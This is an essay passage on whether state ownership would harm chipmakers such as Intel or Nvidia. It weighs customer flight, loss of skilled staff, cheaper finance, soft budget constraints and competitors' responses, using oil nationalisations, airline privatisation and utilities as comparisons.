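A foreign customer may avoid a state-controlled supplier because it expects to be cut off in a crisis. This matters more for chips than for oil, because one country's oil can replace another's, while a chip designer has to adapt its product to one foundry's process and show the foundry its plans. Adapting to a new foundry takes time, so lost trust would show up in the next generation of products rather than in this year's sales. Intel's growing revenue in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its foreign customers don't mind the American state as a shareholder. So far, the argument that state control deters foreign customers rests on reasoning and on companies' warnings, such as Intel's to its investors.

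Losing even a few customers would sharply reduce a foundry's profit, because most of its costs are fixed. If a foundry has sales of $10 billion and costs of $8 billion, all fixed, losing a tenth of its sales halves its profit.

Commercial buyers can also leave because government orders keep delaying theirs. The vaccine orders of 2020 and 2021 held up Horizon's eye drug for months, but that case doesn't show whether customers later moved to other suppliers, which would damage the firm they left.

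The loss of skilled staff is better documented, at least in oil. Foreigners made up about 12 per cent of Venezuela's oil workers in 1957 and about 2 per cent by the takeover. They had held the most important technical and managerial posts, and in 1970 more than 70 per cent of them had university degrees. In Algeria, foreigners held 98 per cent of managerial and engineering jobs in 1962 and 28 per cent in 1971. Saudi Arabia took full control of the oil company Aramco by 1980 but let its former American owners keep running the fields, with foreigners making up almost half the workforce. Saudi production rose by 167 per cent in the 1970s, while Venezuela's fell by more than 40 per cent. The two countries differ in many other ways, including geology, but in Çakır Melek's model the change in the workforce accounts for a large part of Venezuela's loss of productivity.

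A government can order a chip company to deliver wafers, but it can't order good ideas for the next design or easily make engineers stay. Nvidia's designers could find work at Google or AMD within weeks, whereas a foreign oil engineer usually had to leave the country. The Saudi example suggests that a new state owner should change the managers and their pay as little as possible. Roosevelt took the same approach at the plants he seized.

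State backing can make finance cheaper, since lenders expect the government to rescue the firm. Dewenter and Malatesta found that state-owned companies carried more debt than private ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't show how much interest they paid. Megginson's *Privatization, State Capitalism, and State Ownership of Business in the 21st Century* has a section on state guarantees and bailouts. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University thinks public equity could speed up development in strategic industries, though it questions whether equity stakes suit every mineral supply chain. Cheaper finance would help a chipmaker more than most firms, because it must pay for a fab years before the fab earns anything.

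A state-owned firm that can't go bankrupt has less reason to cut costs or abandon a bad project. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. Poland's reforms in 1990 were close to a test of it. The government stopped bailing out state firms, tightened bank lending and exposed the firms to competition, and many improved significantly over the next three years without changing owners. A government that wanted to own a chipmaker without weakening it would have to convince the firm that it wouldn't be bailed out, which is difficult if the government bought it because the country can't do without it.

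Competitors may gain or lose when the state becomes an owner. When Britain privatised British Airways in 1987, the shares of its American competitors fell by 7 per cent on average, and fares on the routes they shared fell by 14.3 per cent. Investors apparently expected a private British Airways to be a tougher competitor. By the same reasoning, nationalising Nvidia could help AMD. But if Washington used export licences and tariffs to help the firm it owned, as critics of the Intel stake fear, AMD would lose instead. Such harm to Intel's rivals is suspected but has not yet been measured.

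### Where oil and utilities are poor guides to chips

An oilfield keeps most of its value under a bad manager because a better one can pump the oil later, but chip designs lose value even if nobody makes mistakes. If a design loses value as fast as stored chips do, it is worth about 28 per cent less when released a year late and more than 60 per cent less when released three years late. The state airlines in Ehrlich's study took about ten years to fall 15 to 18 per cent behind. A nationalised chip designer could keep its factories' orders running smoothly and still lose more than that by releasing one product late.

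Studies that measure barrels per worker do not capture this risk. The drilling studies come closer to capturing it, because exploration is the oil industry's nearest equivalent to research. Partnerships between states and foreign companies drilled far more wells than domestic regimes but did not find more giant fields. A state could likewise pay for a lot of chip research and get few competitive chips, although finding oil depends much more on luck than designing a processor does.

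Utilities are a poor guide to chip firms for a different reason: their customers mostly can't leave. A household buys electricity from whoever owns the wires, so a state power company can be slow and expensive for decades and still sell everything it makes. Cloud companies can design their own accelerators if Nvidia's fall behind, and Google and Amazon already do. The telephone studies that Megginson and Netter reviewed found clear gains from opening markets to competition, and less clear gains from private ownership alone. If that holds for chips, merging all the designers into one national company would do more damage than buying one of them and leaving the others to compete.

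The older comparisons apply better to the parts of the chip industry where products change slowly. A fab that makes the same transistors for cars year after year is more like a refinery than Nvidia. A state could own such a fab for a decade without ruining it if it kept the engineers and paid for maintenance.
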